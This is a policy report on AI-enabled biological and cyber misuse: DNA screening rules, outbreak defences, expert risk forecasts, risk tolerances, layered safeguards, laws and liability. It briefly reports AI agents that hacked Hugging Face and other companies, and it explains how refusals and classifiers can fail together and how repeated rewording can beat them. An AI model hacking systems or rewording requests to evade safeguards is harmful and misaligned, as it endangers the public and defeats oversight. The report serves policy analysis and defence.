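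In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) reports a follow-up test of four updated screening programs on fragments of altered proteins. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and upgrades improved the other two. This exceeded what US rules then required, but each update responds to the design software available at the time, so the testing has to continue.

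NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in proteins that AI designs, without spoiling their function. A supplier could use the mark to tell where a design came from. But an attacker could choose design software that adds no mark, so a missing mark would not prove that an order was safe.

### The law in late 2026

American guidance on nucleic acid screening began in 2010 as voluntary best practice. The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, but President Trump overturned that requirement by executive order in mid-2025 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

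NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. To win approval, a supplier must:

- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
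- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers and screening services, which until now have mostly vouched for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect only in October 2027.

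The new US rules on synthetic DNA do not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. This is a serious gap, because a lone attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes suppliers will start screening all their customers. Suppliers that serve universities may find this simpler than running two systems, but those with only private customers have little reason to do it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

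Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. The House bill dates from 31 August and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them. NTI wants the new Congress to pass a combined version that covers every synthetic DNA supplier that sells in or from the United States. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that covers the whole market. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that such a law would protect them from careless competitors, who would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA.

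The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. The UK government published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. This seems likely for large exporters, but not for small companies that sell only in their own country.

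### Equipment and laboratories

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the order. The new US policy requires that these machines run only jobs authorised by a verified screening service, apart from limited offline use. The policy covers only new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace those, but don't have to. The owner of a machine also has plenty of time to tamper with it.

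The Belfer Center would go further and require a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment. Buyers would need approval before buying, and the government would register each owner and track resales. This could work for a few specialised machines, but it would be a poor way to control incubators and centrifuges, which hospitals and schools use every day. Export controls already cover some equipment, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that governments lack the capacity to enforce them as the technical barriers fall.

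In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, which also vets the staff who handle the pathogens. Congress strengthened these rules after the 2001 anthrax letters. The rules make theft harder, but vetting could still miss an insider like the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the letters.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that governments have concentrated on deliberate attacks and neglected accidents. AI lets more people attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and researchers in poorly funded laboratories with no safety staff. Even if each experiment stays as safe as before, doubling the number of experiments would roughly double the number of accidents. Weapons programmes also have accidents, as in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least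 66 people.

GovAI recommends four first steps:

- Developers should require proof of good laboratory safety before giving anyone access to the riskiest biological AI.
- A central registry should collect accidents and near misses that involve AI.
- Insurers, funders and investors should check a laboratory's safety standards.
- Automated laboratories should have containment standards and rules for when to halt an experiment for human review.

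The training, record-keeping and locked storage that prevent accidents also make it harder for an insider to remove a sample unnoticed, but safety inspections will not find someone working in secret. GovAI presents safety as a foundation for measures against attackers, not a substitute for them. OpenAI already considers safety controls when institutions apply for its biology programme, and the first step would extend this practice to other developers.

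### Detecting an outbreak

An attacker who releases a pathogen may not announce it, so the first sign could be sick people in several hospitals. Doctors report unusual illnesses, laboratories identify the cause, and health agencies look for clusters. Wastewater testing can detect a pathogen before many people seek treatment.

Early detection matters because cases of a contagious disease grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, health workers who detect an outbreak 20 days sooner face a sixteenth as many cases, for example 500 instead of 8,000. They can still trace the contacts of 500 people. Early detection also helps with anthrax, which rarely spreads between people, because antibiotics work best before symptoms appear.

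Most monitoring looks for particular diseases, so it could miss an engineered one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar or suddenly more common. This costs more, and governments have so far used it on a small scale. The Belfer Center proposes combining hospital, wastewater, air and genetic data in one American system and using AI to search it for warning signs.

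False alarms could make a detection system useless. The US BioWatch programme samples the air in cities for biological agents, but natural microbes have often set it off, and officials lost trust in it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). A new system needs a quick second test to check each alarm, and somebody with the authority to act on the result.

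### Masks and clean air

Masks and clean air can protect people even when nobody knows what the pathogen is. A respirator is a mask that seals against the face, and a well-fitted one filters out most airborne particles, whether they carry flu or an engineered virus. Ventilation, filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light remove or disable pathogens in a room.

A standard model of airborne infection, called Wells–Riley, shows how much clean air can help:

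**chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)**

Here e is about 2.718, and the dose measures how much of the pathogen a person breathes in. The dose is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If people in a crowded room have a 40% chance of infection, tripling the clean air cuts that chance to about 16%. The model assumes that air mixes evenly, so it understates the danger to someone sitting beside an infected person.

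Few places are ready for a biological attack. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year. Engineers published a standard for cleaner indoor air in 2023, but it is voluntary unless a local building code adopts it.

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI favours attackers because software improves quickly while physical defences do not. This is a good reason to build those defences early. Governments can store reusable respirators for years, and a better AI model does not make a filter less effective. Respirators and filters do little, however, against a pathogen that spreads through food, water or insects.

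### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines and drugs usually have to match the pathogen. Governments can stockpile them for known threats, and the United States says it has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. A vaccine for a new virus has to be designed, tested, manufactured and distributed. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and that December Western countries approved the first vaccines to complete large trials, but much of the world waited far longer for vaccines.

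AI can speed up the early stages of drug development. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets. Trials and manufacturing remain slow. An international plan aims to deliver vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which would require prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and factories that are already running. American support for such work has become less reliable. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are the type that scientists can redesign fastest.

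Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which also help in natural epidemics, and calls DNA screening only one tool among many.

### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The estimates cover accidents as well as attacks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

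| Assumption | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make a live flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same AI ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts considered the safeguards only in the flu scenario, where their estimate without safeguards was 1.25% rather than 1.5%. The safeguards removed about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added.

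The 0.4% forecast assumed that developers would keep frontier models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and that the major economies would legally require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. These conditions do not hold in late 2026. Chinese companies publish very capable open-weight models, and the new American screening rules do not cover private buyers. The forecast therefore applies to a better-protected world than the present one, and it does not show how much screening alone would achieve.

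All of these numbers are judgements. No experiment has compared the number of epidemics with and without safeguards, and there are too few past cases to calculate a rate. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial started the 1977 flu pandemic. The experts also misjudged how quickly AI would improve. Most thought it would not match the virologists on a written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The true risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because AI that scores well on the test has not so far turned most beginners into competent virologists. The survey is better evidence that specialists think both kinds of safeguard are worth having than it is of how many lives the safeguards would save.

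### Lone attackers and states

In August 2026 RAND published a report, led by Steph Guerra, on how to prevent attacks at least roughly ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic. It proposes nine overlapping defences of four kinds: limiting access to dangerous information, limiting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attackers. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the researchers compared six types of attacker, from a poorly funded individual to a state nearly as scientifically advanced as the United States.

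A lone attacker with little training is easier to block than to deter. They have to buy DNA and equipment, so a refused order may end the plan. The threat of punishment will not deter someone who expects to die or wants society to collapse.

A state has its own laboratories, scientists and pathogen samples, so a supplier's refusal to fill an order hardly matters. But its leaders may hold back if they expect other governments to trace the attack to them and retaliate, or if they expect the attack to achieve little. States also have practical reasons for restraint, because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, as CNAS (2024) points out, and a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it.

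Deterrence also has weaknesses. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. Retaliation requires proof of who was responsible, and an engineered virus might pass for a natural one. Investing in genetic forensics and intelligence would therefore strengthen the threat of punishment. Good preparation can deter an attack even if investigators would never identify the culprit, because a state gains less from attacking a country that can contain an outbreak quickly. This is the central idea of the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026).

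Well-funded groups may be the hardest to stop. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s. It had millions of dollars but fewer than two dozen technical members, and its biological attacks failed largely for lack of skill. A similar group today could buy a DNA synthesiser, recruit a trained biologist and ask an AI model why an experiment had failed. It would also have no country to protect from retaliation.

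The best chance of stopping such a group may be to notice it early. RAND recommends that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies combine their warning signs. A question blocked by an AI company, a cancelled DNA order and an unusual equipment purchase might each look harmless, but together they could justify an investigation. Combining these records could also put an innocent scientist under suspicion, so the system would need strict limits on who can search them and a way to correct mistakes. It would also need foreign partners, because several of RAND's defences become weaker if the United States acts alone. The hardest of these defences would take more than four years to build.

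## How are acceptable levels of misuse risk set and enforced?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much misuse risk is acceptable, and they rarely put a number on it. Laws in Europe and the United States require the largest developers to write safety plans and follow them, but none sets a maximum probability of harm. Courts have barely begun to consider who should pay when someone misuses a model.

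### The risk-management cycle

Engineers who run dangerous technology identify what could go wrong and estimate how likely and how harmful each failure would be. They set a tolerance, the most risk they will accept, and apply defences. Then they estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains. If it exceeds the tolerance, they add defences and estimate again, or they keep the technology out of use.

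*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples of numerical risk tolerances. In American aviation, a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. Regulators set this limit, not the companies. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

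Aviation and nuclear engineers can estimate such small risks because they have decades of records on how parts fail. AI developers have few records of serious misuse and, unlike failing parts, attackers look for ways around each defence.

### Capability thresholds in place of tolerances

Most AI developers set capability thresholds rather than acceptable levels of risk. When a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as meaningfully helping a novice make a known biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards. Thresholds are practical because a company can test for an ability before release. But a capability threshold doesn't reflect how many people can use the model. A model that crosses the biology threshold poses a small risk if only 50 vetted laboratories can use it and a much larger one if anybody can download it.

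*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

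All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not state how likely such harm would have to be for it to withhold a model. Outsiders could not tell whether it would accept a yearly chance of one in 20 or one in a million. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

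The scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than it promises. They also depend on the judgement of SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. The lack of stated probabilities is a firmer finding than the rankings because it depends little on how the researchers scored each document.

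OpenAI and Anthropic also said they could judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's policy said it might lower its own requirements if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's model would then add little risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company does it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all.

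### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattack

A tolerance is useful only if someone can estimate the risk. Murray and colleagues, also at SaferAI, tried to do this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading intelligence service. They split each attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They then used past incidents and expert review to estimate the risk before AI gave attackers any real help, based on the number of attackers, how often they attacked, how likely each step was to succeed and how much damage a successful attack did.

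They then measured AI's ability by the hardest task it could complete in one of two sets of hacking exercises. Experts estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could complete that task. A computer drew many combinations of values from the experts' ranges to calculate a spread of possible yearly losses.

This simplified example uses invented numbers for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded.

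| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 70% |
| Running the malware | 50% | 60% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 50% |
| Locking the files | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that all four steps succeed | 6% | 8.4% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $24 million | $42 million |

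Every figure in the "With AI" column is a guess about how skill at test exercises translates into real crime. If another expert thought AI would let each group make 50 attempts instead of 25, the expected loss would double to $84 million.

Nine human experts made these guesses for only one of SaferAI's models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. When they tried both methods on the ransomware model, the estimates of each step's chance of success differed by less than 6% on average. But Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

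Claude's estimates also implied that 2025 AI slightly reduced the danger from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges being narrower than those in the original data.

Critics of numerical risk models warn of false precision, and these results support them, since a figure such as $42 million looks more precise than the guesses it is based on. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and leave out how defenders would respond. But a company that releases an AI system without an estimate has still judged the risk acceptable, and nobody can examine its reasoning. A published risk model at least lets critics identify the step they dispute.

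For now, such models are better for comparing defences than for certifying that an AI system is safe. They should improve fastest for common crimes, because researchers can check each forecast against the following year's losses.

### Layers that fail together

Developers combine several safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still faces another. Suppose someone trying to make a pathogen has to get past a model's refusals, a classifier and a DNA supplier's checks, and each stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. If the three fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through is:

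**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%**

Now suppose that any wording that gets past the refusals also gets past the classifier. The classifier then stops nothing that the refusals missed, and the share becomes:

**0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%**

If there were 50 attempts a year and society tolerated one success every ten years, the independent barriers would meet that limit by letting through only one attempt every 20 years. With the shared weakness, one attempt would succeed every two years, five times the tolerated rate. Testing each barrier separately would give the same 90% in both cases, so to find the weakness a company has to test whether the attempts that beat the refusals also beat the classifier.

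Refusals and classifiers are likely to share weaknesses because both respond to the same conversation. A criminal who steals a trusted-access account gets past the identity check and also faces looser filters. Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's identity checks, classifiers and monitoring all at once. The DNA supplier's check is more independent because a different company examines a physical order. Strengthening that check may therefore reduce the risk more than adding another filter to the model.

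Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Few people could place 1,000 suspicious DNA orders, but rewording a request to an AI model 1,000 times is easy unless the developer closes the account.

### Laws and pledges in December 2026

Separate rules cover military AI and synthetic DNA. The main rules and pledges for AI developers are:

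| Rule | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | The state's emergency office receives reports and its attorney general enforces the law | $1 million per violation |
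| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| US federal policy | No general duty to assess misuse risk | A Commerce Department centre tests models by agreement with companies | None specific to misuse safeguards |
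| Paris Call | Signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, some outside testing and alerts about serious incidents | Nobody | None |

The EU's rules are the strictest. A developer can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to assess. The developer must decide in advance what risk it will accept, leave a safety margin and justify each release to the AI Office. But the developer chooses the acceptable level itself, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the code allows risk to be estimated in words, such as "moderate", as well as in numbers.

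The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order changes and have the model withdrawn from the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These cases involve autonomous action by AI rather than misuse, but they will show how willing the Commission is to use powers that also cover safeguards against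 misuse.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concentrates on catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model helped a thousand gangs steal $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which makes the future of the California and New York laws less certain. The federal government can still use other powers, such as the export controls it used to restrict Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

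Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA criticized the text as too weak to bind its signatories. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits and calls for outside testing only "where appropriate". Sharing alerts between companies could still help, since one company may see only part of a misuse campaign.

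### Companies that grade themselves

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. A commitment that a company "may consider" pausing development is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found such language in most of the frameworks they studied, and note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is also small for a large company. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales could owe up to $600 million under the EU's rules, but only $1 million per violation in California.

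Outside testers help only if they are independent. Ziosi and colleagues describe early "external" audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. A regulator could instead assign auditors from a rotating list, pay them from a common fund and protect their right to publish. Auditors also need deep access to a model, which creates another route for leaks.

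The EU can examine models itself, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Companies therefore still do much of the checking themselves. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains that developers must assign people to oversee, manage and monitor risks, and to provide assurance that the controls work. This would fill a gap, because seven of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's comparison scored zero on internal audit.

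Aviation shows that even a strict numerical limit needs independent checks. American regulators had delegated much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

### Models beyond the rules' reach

Rules for developers may burden careful companies while attackers download a model from someone else. SaferAI's comparison could not include Alibaba or DeepSeek, because neither had published a framework. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, a smaller developer could build a dangerous model without meeting either condition.

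The EU's AI Act covers the most capable open-weight models, including foreign ones offered in Europe. The European Commission could fine a developer after release, but nobody can recall published weights, so the Commission has to demand tests and changes before publication.

The laws are still useful in the months before open-weight models catch up, because requiring companies to test for and report new hacking abilities gives defenders an earlier warning.

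### Liability

No court appears to have ordered an AI developer to pay damages for a weapon or cyberattack that a user deliberately produced with its model. A victim in the United States would usually have to prove that the developer was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused the harm. The developer would argue that the user caused the harm, and might add that the user could have used another model.

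In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul merely because the group used their services. An AI company may be easier to sue, because its model writes new instructions for the user instead of carrying other people's messages. But the ruling suggests that providing a general service to the public, including some terrorists, is not enough to make a company liable.

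Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users have progressed further in court. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for some of her claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling. It also did not involve an attacker who deliberately misused the system.

The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI. A manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defective product just because someone else's act contributed to the damage. This could help victims of misuse, but they would still have to show that the model was defective, and courts have yet to decide whether weak safeguards count as a defect. The rules exempt free software supplied outside a business, which may protect some publishers of open-weight models.

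The threat of lawsuits can push companies to prevent ordinary crimes, but it is a weak defence against catastrophe. No AI developer could pay for a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, and a company has little financial reason to prepare for losses larger than those that would bankrupt it. American nuclear plants must carry insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared compensation fund. A similar duty for AI developers would guarantee victims some money and give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards, though insurers would have to estimate the risk before they could set a price.
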